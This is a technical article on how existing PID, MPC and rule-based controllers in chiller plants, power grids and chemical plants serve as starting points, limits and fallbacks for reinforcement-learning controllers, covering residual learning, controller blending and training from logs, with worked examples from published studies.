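# Existing controllers as starting points and fallbacks for learned control of buildings, power grids and process plants

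## The controllers already in place and what a learned controller adds

Large buildings, power grids and process plants such as refineries run on automatic controllers that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. The existing controller, also called the legacy or incumbent controller, is the one that ran the equipment before anyone added learning. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, most often through reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers have proposed learned controllers in all three sectors, largely to save energy or to handle conditions that fixed rules handle poorly. The existing controller, which operators already know, can give the learned one a starting point, limit what it may do, and take over when it fails.

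### A chiller plant, from the valves up

The cooling plant of a large building is a useful example because it contains every layer of control. Its main machines are chillers, which work like very large refrigerators. They cool water, which pumps send round the building to take heat out of the air. A separate circuit, the condenser loop, carries that heat to a cooling tower outside, where evaporation removes it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of RL by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two such plants, one at a university and one in a complex of shops, restaurants and flats.

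The lowest layer consists of control loops. A loop, as NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, has a sensor, a controller and an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and commands the actuator so as to close the gap. The usual rule for doing this is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative:

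$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the error, the difference between setpoint and measurement, and $u$ is the command. The first term is proportional to the present error, the second keeps adjusting the command as long as even a small error persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. Tuning a loop means choosing the three constants. Many loops omit the third term and are called PI loops.

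Control loops can be nested. In a building, one loop holds the water leaving a chiller at, say, 6.67 °C, and PID controllers elsewhere use that water to hold each room at its own setpoint. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that colder water makes the rooms easier to control (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning).

In most plants, a set of if-then rules called the sequence of operations sets the 6.67 and determines how many chillers run. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) gives a simple rule for the number of chillers, based on the ratio of the cooling load to the combined capacity of the chillers now running. If the ratio is above an upper threshold, another chiller starts; if it is below a lower threshold, one stops; otherwise the number stays the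 same.

The threshold for stopping a second chiller must be well below the threshold for starting it, or the plant will keep switching it on and off. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated an office plant with two 781 kW chillers and found it sensible to start the second at a load of about 720 kW, or 0.92 of the running capacity. With both running, the ratio drops to 0.46, so a stop threshold of 0.5 would shut the second chiller down immediately and the cycle would repeat.

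The sequence of operations also fixes the order in which machines start. In one building specification, *Sequence of Operations for HVAC Controls*, the condenser pump can start only when water is confirmed in the cooling tower and the outdoor air is above 50 °F (10 °C). The chilled water pump and the tower fans can start only after the condenser pump.

Some plants have an optimising layer as well, and the usual kind is model predictive control (MPC). It holds a model $f$ of how the plant responds to commands, and at each step it solves

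$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

together with whatever limits apply to temperatures, flows and so on. The $x_k$ are the predicted states of the plant, the $u_k$ the planned commands, and $\ell$ the cost of each step. MPC applies only the first command, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. A plant with a cold-water tank could plan a whole day of charging and discharging this way, carry out the first hour, and then replan. The drawback is the model, which, as Luo and colleagues object, someone has to build, check and maintain for each building.

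Operators can overrule the automatic layers. They watch the plant on screens, where they can change setpoints, and they can put a machine under manual control. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) template for military buildings, *Sequences of Operation for HVAC Control* (2015), gives air handlers and pumps a switch with the positions hand, off and auto. It also has the local hardware fall back to a default weekly schedule if 95 minutes pass without a message from the central scheduling software.

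Interlocks are separate from all these layers. An interlock is hard-wired or separately programmed logic that stops equipment when a limit is passed or an alarm sounds. The University of Kentucky's *Sequence of Operation* (2015), for example, requires an electrical connection that stops the supply and return fans when the fire alarm goes off. Because the connection is a wire, the software above it cannot cancel the shutdown by changing a setpoint.

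### The same layers on a grid and in a process plant

On a power grid, much of the lowest layer consists of curves that set a device's output according to a local measurement. A generator under droop control raises its output in proportion to the fall in the grid's frequency, without needing any communication. A solar inverter with a volt-var curve supplies reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without delivering net energy) when the local voltage is low, and absorbs it when the voltage is high. Dispatch is the optimising layer, in which the grid operator's software computes how much each generator should produce to meet demand cheaply within the limits of the lines. Protection relays serve as interlocks, disconnecting a line or transformer when a fault occurs. NIST notes that most such devices have local programming that lets them act without the control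 centre.

A refinery or chemical works runs on a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes PID as standard practice at the bottom of this hierarchy. MPC, which plant engineers often call advanced process control, usually sits above PID. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and exists only to bring the process to a safe state.

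### What fixed rules do well and badly

The rule for starting chillers fits on one line. An operator who has read it can predict what the plant will do and, if something goes wrong, work out why the plant behaved as it did. Much of the trust in existing controllers comes from this, and from years of watching them run.

Good rules can also be hard to improve on. For two simulated plants without storage, Zhao and colleagues tried every candidate setting in every hour and kept the one that used the least energy. The result was close to the best any controller could do. It used 1.3% less energy than a well-chosen rule in one plant and 0.18% less in the other. These differences are about the size of the errors in the plant models.

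Some rules are poorly chosen. A common one raises the chilled water temperature in mild weather, because each extra degree makes the chiller roughly 3% more efficient. But warmer water has to flow faster to provide the same cooling, and pump power rises with about the cube of the flow, so 10% more flow takes about a third more pump power. In the simulated plant, two widely used versions of the rule consumed slightly more energy than leaving the setpoint unchanged.

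A wider problem is that engineers tune a plant's loops one at a time, even though its parts interact. Anderson, Young and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, give this as one reason heating and cooling systems perform poorly. For instance, running the tower fans harder uses more power at the tower but can save even more at the chiller. A loop that only holds a water temperature doesn't account for the chiller's electricity use. Luo and colleagues add that there are far too many possible combinations of setpoints for an engineer to work through by hand. The best combination also changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment, as heat exchangers foul and sensors drift.

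### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning puts a rule found by trial and error in place of the written one. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the state was a list of 50 measurements: temperatures, flow rates, which machines were on. The action was a list of 12 setpoints and on-off commands, which the controller could change every five minutes. The reward was the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign. A policy is a rule from states to actions, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

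$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

within limits on the actions and on the resulting temperatures and flows. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. To find out whether an unfamiliar action is better than the usual one, the learner has to try it, and this is exploration.

Like RL, MPC optimises over time. In Lawrence and colleagues' comparison, MPC needs a full model and does its heavy computing while the plant runs, whereas RL can work with little or no model and does most of its computing beforehand. RL is worse than MPC at respecting constraints.

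RL maximizes reward summed over time, so it has most to offer where a decision now changes costs hours later. When Zhao and colleagues gave their simulated plant a cold-water tank and a daily cycle of electricity prices, the learned controller cut the week's cost by 7.8%, against 6.3% for the better of two rules. It did so by charging the tank at midday, when solar power made electricity cheap, and neither rule did this. A schedule with perfect foresight saved 17.4%, so the learned controller achieved less than half of the possible saving. In another test, where the building's own mass stored the cooling, a rule that an engineer had tuned by hand saved 12.0% and the learned controller saved 5.6%.

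Results from live plants look better. Luo and colleagues report energy savings of 9% and 13% over Trane's rules in trials of three months each. Those plants had several chillers and a dozen settings to coordinate, so the rules may have left more room for improvement than in a small simulated plant. Nobody computed an optimum for the live plants, so we don't know how much more could be saved.

Exploration is difficult on live equipment. Sampling every five minutes yields fewer than 300 samples a day, and Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager expects the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. By comparison, the learned controller for the cold-water tank trained for 100,000 hourly steps, which is more than eleven years of plant time but took a laptop less than half an hour. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that model-free RL needs too much data to be useful in industry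 on its own. They found few physical tests, mostly on small tank rigs or for tuning PID loops.

Learning by trial and error can also do damage. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the risk of unsafe actions unacceptable on a grid. They found few cases of training on real equipment, mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, where a bad action might leave an office too warm.

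### Three uses of the existing controller

An existing controller can reduce both the time and the danger of learning. As a prior, it shapes what the learned controller does at first, or how far it may depart from established practice. In residual reinforcement learning, for example, the learner only adds a correction to the existing controller's output. The existing control system can also limit the learned controller by narrowing the commands available to it or by checking each command before it reaches the equipment. A check that blocks or alters commands is called a shield. A fallback is the controller that takes over when someone stops the learned one, or when the learned one fails or looks unsafe. The Simplex architecture is a standard design for making that switch.

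In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system (the computer that normally runs the sequence of operations) ran its own safety checks on each proposed action and could change the action before passing it on. Engineers had also modified the system so that it could switch safely between outside recommendations and its ordinary rules, which served as the fallback.

Neither arrangement makes the existing controller correct. In one of the trials, Trane's rules broke some of the operating limits about as often as the learned controller did. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the engineers revised them. A fallback has its own faults, so anyone relying on one needs to know how it behaves in the conditions that would trigger the switch.

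Using the existing controller as a prior has the longest history in this field. Mason and Grijalva (2019), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management*, date the first application of RL to heating and cooling to 1996, when Charles Anderson's group used it to adjust the output of a PI controller on a heating coil. The combination did better than the PI controller alone. The coil was simulated, according to the group's research page at Colorado State University. Mason and Grijalva also list a 2006 study at a laboratory building in Iowa, where RL combined with MPC did better than either by itself, and a 2008 study that used RL to adjust the signal of a local PID controller.

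Anderson and colleagues recognized early that although their learner improved the control, nothing guaranteed that the system would stay stable while it was learning. In work published in 2000 and 2001, they calculated a region of neural network settings within which the learner and the existing controller together were provably stable. The learner could change the settings freely inside that region, but at its edge the program had to calculate a new region before learning could continue.

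One test used a simulated distillation column whose behaviour differed from the model its controllers had been designed for. A conventional controller had a summed squared error of 0.646. A more cautious design, built to tolerate such differences, reduced the error to 0.286, and adding learning with stability limits to that design reduced it to 0.243. Learning without the limits eventually performed just as well, but the column was unstable at times during learning.

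## Letting the learned controller adjust the existing one

Charles Anderson's early learner adjusted the output of a PI controller, but a learned controller can also act at other points in a control system. Where it acts determines how much of the existing controller keeps working, how often the learned one has to act, and how much harm a bad action can do.

### Where learning can act

A learned controller can act at any of these points in an air handler, the unit that heats or cools air and blows it to the rooms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical air handler, whose control loop opens and closes the valves on the heating and cooling coils to keep the supply air at 55 °F (13 °C) all year. A learned controller could change this target temperature, keep the target but change the loop's constants,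 $K_p$ and $K_i$, add a few percentage points to the valve command that the loop computes, or replace the loop and set the valves itself.

Luo and colleagues controlled their chiller plants through setpoints and on-off commands. Setpoints have several advantages. The lower-level loop keeps correcting for disturbances, so the learned controller needs to act only every few minutes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that room temperatures and carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough to leave that much time for calculation. Operators can also read a setpoint and overwrite it. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the actuators to the existing PID loop so that people can still interpret what the controller does and installation is simpler.

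A new setpoint can't fix a badly tuned loop. If the valve swings back and forth when the target is 55, it will probably do the same at 57. The loop is also not a complete fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, points out that a lower-level controller that follows targets need not be able to do the whole job alone. If the learned controller stops, something else has to supply the target, so engineers need to keep the old setpoint rule ready.

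A control loop has only two or three constants, so there is little to learn. For this reason, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) applies learning on robot arms to the controller's parameters instead of the motor torques. It finds that the set of permitted values also has a simpler shape. In the earlier work it builds on, the learner corrected the torques, and a shield intervened up to about 70% of the time on arms with many joints.

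An engineer's proof or test of stability applies to the parameters the engineer chose, so it may not hold after a learned controller changes them. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that giving a policy direct access to the existing controller's parameters weakens any safety guarantee that controller provides.

Correcting the loop's output leaves its constants unchanged, and the correction can act as fast as the loop. However, two controllers then share one valve and can work against each other.

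Direct control of the actuator gives the learner the most freedom but doesn't always improve results. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compared RL control of electric-car charging hubs with volt-var and volt-watt curves in simulation (a volt-watt curve adjusts real power according to the local voltage). Without limits from the cars, each method left 6 hours of low voltage under mild loading and 17 under heavy loading. With those limits, the curves left 11 hours under mild loading and RL left 12.

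A plant can use several of these points at once. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe them as nested in one plant rather than as competing approaches, though each needs different measurements, models and commissioning work.

### A PID layer inside the policy

A PID controller with fixed constants performs poorly when the plant responds differently at different operating points. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling, preparing a table of constants for different conditions. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to do the scheduling. At every step, the network computes the three PID constants from recent measurements and setpoints, and a fixed formula computes the command from those constants and the error.

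The formula computes the change in the command, not the command itself:

$$\Delta u_t = K_p\,(e_t-e_{t-1}) + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\,e_t\,\Delta t + K_p\,\tau_d\,\frac{e_t-2e_{t-1}+e_{t-2}}{\Delta t}$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ set the strength of the integral and derivative terms, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The formula takes this form because the constants keep changing. An ordinary PID controller multiplies a constant by the stored sum of all past errors. If that sum is 10 and the constant goes from 1 to 2, the command jumps by 10 even though nothing has happened in the plant. In the formula above, new constants affect only the next change in the command.

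The test system was a simulated stirred tank in which substance A turns into B, the product, and B then turns into C. One loop adjusted the cooling temperature to control the concentration of B, and another adjusted the inflow to control the volume. Training covered nine setpoints for B between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³. The test started with a setpoint of 0.075, just below the training range, and then moved to 0.45 and 0.75.

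The score penalises squared errors and control effort, so values closer to zero are better. The network with the PID layer scored −1.33, a fixed PID controller −1.77 and a network without the PID layer −2.08. The comparison with the fixed controller is reasonably fair, because an optimiser had tuned that controller's constants on the same training setpoints. But Bloor and colleagues call the network's advantage over it marginal and say that over-tuning of the fixed controller might explain the difference. The PID layer's benefit is clearer in training. With the layer, the network needed only 16 neurons per layer, compared with 128 without it, and trained in about ten minutes on a laptop.

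In another test, the feed concentration changed, but the controllers didn't measure it. The network with the PID layer scored −1.38 and the one without it −1.76. The test has no score for the fixed PID controller, so the result doesn't show how much the learned constants improved on fixed ones.

The PID layer didn't keep the controller stable at every setpoint. At a setpoint of 0.88, the tank reaches a region where extra heat destroys B faster than it produces it, so a controller that responds to a shortage of B by heating makes the shortage worse. Both the fixed PID controller and the learned one became unstable, scoring −6.81 and −4.04. The network could set the proportional constant anywhere from −5 to 25, and its training hadn't covered the region where large positive values are wrong. After training that included this region, the network reduced the constant, kept the tank stable and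 scored −2.07.

### Learning the numbers in a recipe

Many chemical plants make their product in batches, and operators follow a recipe. For example, they might increase the feed at a set rate until the tank contains a certain mass, hold a set temperature, then close the feed and wait. Experts usually tune the numbers in the recipe from experience. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) keeps the steps of the recipe and uses RL to choose the numbers.

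The test case was a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor whose recipe has three phases and 14 numbers. These include the slopes of the feed ramps, the conditions that end a phase, and, for each phase, the temperature setpoint and two constants of the outer temperature loop. At the start of each phase, the network picks that phase's numbers one by one, based on the state of the reactor. The simulator then runs the whole phase with PI controllers. A batch therefore needs 14 decisions, whereas direct RL chooses the feed and the two cooling-water temperatures repeatedly until the batch ends.

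Training was much easier when the learned controller chose recipe numbers than when it was trained by direct RL. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 controllers by direct RL, using three reward designs and 96 combinations of training settings. Only 58 finished every one of the 50 test batches within five hours. The best broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through, and it was slower than the hand-tuned recipe. Almost all the controllers that chose recipe numbers learned at least a reasonable policy. The best for each reward design finished a batch more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned recipe on average, and none of these three broke a limit in 50 batches. MPC with an exact model of the reactor was faster still.

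Fifty clean batches are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. It is unclear how much of the hour came from adapting to the reactor's state, because the comparison recipe used reasonable fixed numbers rather than the best ones an optimiser could find. Since the network acts only between phases, the PI loops and interlocks must handle any fault during a phase.

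### Adding a learned correction

Residual reinforcement learning leaves the setpoints, constants and recipe as they are and adds a correction to the command:

$$a(s) = a_{\text{existing}}(s) + b\,r(s), \qquad -1 \le r(s) \le 1$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a_{\text{existing}}(s)$ is the existing controller's command and $r(s)$ is the output of a neural network. The constant $b$, in the same units as the command, is the largest correction the engineers allow. Training changes only $r$. If $r$ starts at zero, the plant initially behaves as it did under the existing controller alone.

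The method got its name from robotics. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A hand-written controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and the learned correction dealt with contact and friction, which are hard to model. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-written controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, with or without the correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction. Training took about three hours on the real robot. RL without the hand-written controller needed more samples and performed worse in the end.

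Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) developed the same idea independently in *Residual Policy Learning* and gave it a general form. They observe that the learner can treat the existing controller as part of the plant. The learner sends a correction, the old controller adds its own command, and the plant responds to the sum. Any standard RL method can therefore train the correction. Training also doesn't need the derivative of the existing controller's output. This matters in buildings and process plants, where the existing controller may be a list of if-then rules.

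Silver and colleagues also took two precautions to avoid spoiling a good controller. They set the last layer of the policy network to zero so that its first corrections would be zero. They also trained the critic alone, with the policy fixed, until the critic's error fell below a threshold. The critic is a second network that guides the policy's training by estimating how good each action is, and its guidance is arbitrary until it has been trained.

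Setting all of a network's weights to zero makes its initial output zero, but also makes it difficult for the network to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) give half of the neurons in a layer random weights and the other half the same weights with opposite signs, so that the outputs cancel until training changes the weights.

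Even a correction that starts at zero can disturb the plant, because most RL methods add random noise to the actions to explore. The limit $b$ also covers this noise if the noise is added before the limit is applied.

### How far a limited correction reaches

For example, a solar inverter with a volt-var curve might start absorbing reactive power when the local voltage reaches 1.02 per unit (1.02 times the nominal voltage) and reach its maximum absorption at 1.06. The curve is a straight line between these points, so at 1.04 the inverter absorbs half of its maximum. If $b$ is 20% of the maximum, the learned correction can move absorption at 1.04 to anywhere between 30% and 70% of the maximum.

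Now suppose that full output would lower the voltage by 0.02. The worst correction then shifts the voltage by $0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.004$ before the curve reacts. If the correction reduces absorption, the voltage rises, and the curve responds by absorbing more. The slope of the curve is $1/0.04 = 25$, so the final shift $\Delta v$ satisfies

$$\Delta v = 0.02\,(0.2 - 25\,\Delta v), \qquad \Delta v = \frac{0.004}{1+0.5} \approx 0.0027$$

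Once the voltage settles, the inverter absorbs about 37% of its maximum instead of 30%, because the curve has cancelled a third of the correction. With a correction in the other direction, it absorbs about 63%.

The limit that keeps the correction harmless can also keep it too small to be useful. If the best output for the whole network were 10%, no amount of training would get this learner there, because settling at that output would take a correction of 60% of the maximum. A correction that large could raise the voltage from 1.04 to 1.052, above the common upper limit of 1.05, before the curve reacted.

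### Residual learning on simulated networks

*Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for the best size of this limit on simulated distribution networks with 33, 69 and 118 buses, or connection points. The existing controller was an optimiser rather than a volt-var curve. It used a model of the lines to choose the reactive power of every device, aiming to reduce losses and keep voltages within limits. Because grid operators often have inaccurate line data, the researchers gave the optimiser resistance and reactance values that were 50% too high in the two smaller networks and 30% too high in the largest.

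The learner added a correction for each device. In the main test the correction could span half the device's range, so a device able to supply or absorb 2 MVAr (a unit of reactive power) could receive a correction of up to 1 MVAr either way. The network's last-layer weights started between −0.001 and 0.001. Inverters respond quickly and one setting doesn't constrain the next, so the learner only had to maximise the immediate reward, which is easier than managing a cold-water tank.

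For the first ten days the learner only collected data, and the combined controller performed about as well as the optimiser. Its performance then fluctuated slightly before improving. By the last 50 of the 300 days, it was considerably better than the optimiser and slightly better than RL without an existing controller.

Liu and colleagues compared each method with an optimiser that had correct line data. Plain RL ended up close to the optimiser, and residual RL cut the remaining gap by 44%, 50% and 75% in the three networks. To find out why, they also trained a residual learner whose correction could use the full range of each device. This version cut the gap by 28%, 15% and 55%, and limiting the correction to a smaller range accounted for the rest of the improvement.

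Performance peaked with a limit of about 60% of the range in the two smaller networks and 30% in the largest. Smaller limits put the best action out of reach, while with larger ones the learner had more actions to search and its critic was less accurate.

Nobody knows the right limit beforehand, so the method added a second correction, limited to 20%, on top of the first. This cut plain RL's gap by 81%, 80% and 78%. It also weakened the protection, because the two corrections together could move a 2 MVAr device by up to 1.4 MVAr.

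Voltages were probably less steady during training than the smooth start in these results suggests. The learner drew its corrections at random around the network's output during training, but the performance curves come from tests with that randomness switched off. The study also assumes that one central controller receives measurements from every bus, whereas a volt-var curve needs only the local voltage.

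### Newer work on grids, process plants and buildings

*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) also limits the learned correction, but trains the network without trial and error. AI data centres draw power unevenly because thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging data. The paper uses a battery and a supercapacitor to smooth this demand. A filter assigns the slow part of each fluctuation to the battery and the fast part to the supercapacitor. A neural network then adds limited corrections to both commands, based on a preview of the load, and the program clips each sum to what the device can deliver. The researchers trained the network offline, using a model of the storage to calculate how each correction would change the result.

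In a simulation of a 140-bus grid, the largest frequency swing at any generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 mHz. That appears to be the effect of the whole system, including the storage and rules, so we can't tell from it how much the learned corrections contributed.

For process plants, Braniff and Tian built a network that at first reproduces a linear MPC controller exactly. Extra layers, which start at zero, let it learn what the linear model misses. They set no fixed limit $b$, and small learning steps are meant to keep the policy close to where it started. They also removed random exploration.

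The test used a simulated reactor, based on a real accident, that can run away above 480 K. The controller never exceeded that temperature in 50 training episodes, while one run of plain RL exceeded it once and another nine times. Learning reduced the average cost over ten test episodes only from 94.32 to 92.22, and four of the ten got slightly worse. Nearly all of the benefit came from the MPC controller that the network started with.

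On a simulated pendulum, the same method helped mainly when the linear controller failed. In eight of ten test episodes, the linear controller already did well and training changed almost nothing. In the two where it failed, training reduced the control penalty from about 1,350 to 127.

In buildings, researchers have more often used learning for something other than correcting the existing loop's output. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four roles for RL in their review: tuning a PID loop, replacing it, working with MPC, and generating setpoints and schedules. One reason the list doesn't include adding a correction to the loop's output may be that the integral term in most building loops tends to cancel it.

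### When the correction fails

Suppose a PI loop keeps supply air at 55 °F with the cooling valve 40% open, and a learned controller adds 10 percentage points. The valve opens to 50% and the air gets colder. The integral term responds to the error and keeps falling until the valve is back at 40%, with the PI loop now contributing 30 and the learned controller 10. In general, once the air is back at its setpoint,

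$$K_i\int e\,d\tau = u^{*} - b\,r$$

where $u^{*}$ is the valve position that holds the setpoint. Any steady correction disappears in this way. If the reward favours colder air, training may push the correction up to its limit, and the integral term will cancel that as well.

The integral term still holds the offset that cancelled the correction, so if someone switches the learned controller off, the valve drops at once from 40% to 30%, and the air is too warm until the integral term recovers. A correction can still help a PI loop return to its setpoint faster after a disturbance, but for a lasting change the learned controller should adjust the setpoint. The volt-var curve cancelled only a third of the correction because it has no integral term.

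Saturation is another problem. At a voltage of 1.055, the curve in the example already has the inverter absorbing 87.5% of its maximum, so only 12.5 points of a 20-point correction can take effect. Every correction between 12.5 and 20 points has the same result and earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide the learner's choice among them. Liu and colleagues clip the sum and treat the clipping as part of the plant. *SwingRL* (2026), which deals with loads hanging from cables, adds the correction before the command passes through its limits and smoothing. It also gives the network the command that the existing controller alone would have produced after the same limits and smoothing, so the correction can depend on how much room is left.

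Silver and colleagues write that if the existing controller is nearly perfect, the learned part only corrects it; if it is far from ideal, its commands are merely "hints" that help the learner explore. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a block to a target using a controller written for a surface with much more friction. The controller pushed the block off the table, and learning a correction took a million simulated steps.

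A correction like that has to be large enough to overrule the existing controller, so $b$ no longer offers much protection. A very good existing controller, on the other hand, leaves little to gain, as Zhao and colleagues found for chiller plants without storage. Residual RL fits best between these extremes, where the existing controller is sound and its errors are small and measurable. *Physical AI* recommends it in similar cases and calls for broader validation when learning has a larger role.

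### Blending two complete controllers

Instead of learning a correction, engineers can train a complete second controller and take a weighted average of the two commands:

$$a(s) = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{existing}}(s) + \lambda\,a_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the learned controller is trusted. Tongxin Li and co-authors proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) that a mixture of two controllers can fail to keep the plant stable even if each controller does so by itself.

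A small example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ and $y$ be the temperature errors in two connected parts of a plant. Under the existing controller, the next $x$ is three times the present $y$, and the next $y$ is zero. Under the learned controller, the next $y$ is three times the present $x$, and the next $x$ is zero. If both errors start at 1, either controller removes them in two steps. The existing one produces errors of 3 and 0, then 0 and 0, and the learned one produces 0 and 3, then 0 and 0.

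With equal weights, the next $x$ is 1.5 times $y$ and the next $y$ is 1.5 times $x$. Errors that start at 1 grow to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and keep growing. Under either controller alone, an error passes between $x$ and $y$ in only one direction and dies out, but the mixture passes errors both ways and enlarges them at each step. This can't happen in a linear plant with a single state, but buildings, grids and process plants have many states that interact.

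A learned controller can make the mixture unstable even when it has a small weight. Li and colleagues show that for any linear controller and any fixed weight between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that makes the mixture unstable. When the second controller is a neural network, this is hard to rule out in advance.

The blend can also be written as the existing command plus $\lambda\,(a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{existing}})$. This looks like residual RL, but the correction here can grow with the errors, whereas residual RL's correction $b\,r(s)$ can't. If the existing controller in the example runs with a correction that changes each error by at most 0.2 per step, then $y$ soon stays within 0.2 and $x$ within $3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8$. Both errors remain bounded, although $x$ can be four times the size of the correction.

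That calculation needs a model of the plant and is valid only where the model is valid. *Physical AI* likewise says that, for residual learning in general, a formal assurance requires stated assumptions about the plant and the feedback, a limit on the correction, and a stability analysis.

Li and colleagues propose adapting the weight while the system runs, aiming for both consistency and robustness. Consistency means performing close to the optimum when the learned controller's advice is good, and robustness means staying stable, with limited losses, when the advice is bad. Raising a fixed weight favours consistency but reduces robustness. An adaptive weight can start by giving the learned controller some influence, then fall if the results don't justify it. If the weight reaches zero, the existing controller runs alone, so the method depends on having one that can stabilise the plant by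 itself.

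## Training from the existing controller's records and behaviour

Residual learning and blending need the existing controller to keep running beside the learned one. Another approach is to train the learned controller on the existing controller's records. A building management system that stores its measurements and commands every nine minutes collects about 58,000 examples a year of what the controller did and what happened next. The learned controller can be trained to copy those commands, or the results can be used to find which commands to change.

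### Copying the old policy

Behavioural cloning treats copying as ordinary supervised learning. Given the logged states $x_t$ and commands $u_t$, it looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left\|u_t-\pi_\theta(x_t)\right\|^2$$

This training involves no experiments on the plant. Once the copy behaves enough like the existing controller, engineers let it control the plant and train it further with reinforcement learning, a step known as fine-tuning.

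A copy of the existing controller is a less exact starting point than a correction that starts at zero. Braniff and Tian could build a network that matched their MPC controller exactly because linear MPC has a known mathematical form, but a network fitted to logs only approximates the controller's rules. Its errors can also build up. If the copy opens a valve slightly too far, the room may reach a temperature that rarely appears in the logs. The copy is less accurate there, so its next command may be worse.

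An early building example is Gnu-RL, which Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, tested in simulation and in a real room. Its policy is a small MPC controller with a linear model of the room,

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B_u\,u_t+B_d\,d_t$$

where $x$ is the room temperature, $u$ the command and $d$ the disturbances, such as weather and occupancy. Pre-training adjusts $A$, $B_u$ and $B_d$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \lambda\left\|x_{t+1}-\hat{x}_{t+1}\right\|^2+\left\|u_t-\hat{u}_t\right\|^2$$

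The hats mark the policy's own prediction and command. An engineer who distrusts the old controller can raise $\lambda$, so predicting the temperature counts for more than matching the command. The two aims can conflict, as they did in the house trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025).

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with MPC built in and ordinary neural networks to copy the same year of PI control in three simulated buildings. The MPC policy already outperformed the PI controller in two of the buildings before it began trial-and-error learning. The best neural network only approached the PI controller's performance after five more simulated years.

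Gnu-RL ran in a real 20 m² conference room on a university campus from 5 to 25 June 2019. It chose an airflow setpoint every 15 minutes, and the existing PID loop moved the damper. The old controller often missed its temperature target, so the researchers trained the copy on 20 days from 2017 when the old controller had done reasonably well. The copy closely matched the logged commands in tests, but it overshot the target when it first took control and cooled too little in the second week. By the end, it tracked the target reasonably well.

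Over the three weeks, Gnu-RL used 16.7% less cooling than Chen and colleagues estimated the old controller would have used. Its typical temperature error was about 1.0 °F, compared with 2.4 and 2.7 °F in two earlier Junes. But the old controller cooled the room on a fixed schedule from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., while Gnu-RL had the booking calendar and an occupancy sensor. A simple rule with the same information might have saved much of that cooling.

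The estimate for the old controller is also uncertain. It came from records for June 2017 and June 2018, adjusted for weather and for the length of the trial. The room used 169 kWh of cooling in June 2017 and 131 kWh in June 2018, even though June 2018 was warmer, and this unexplained difference is larger than the saving.

### Learning from the logs alone

Offline RL, also called batch RL, looks for better commands than the old ones without trying them on the plant. The critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward from taking command $a$ in state $s$. For each logged step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

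$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Some commands that never appear in the logs will have estimates that are too high, and the maximum tends to select them. A learner connected to the plant would try such a command, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the logged behaviour.

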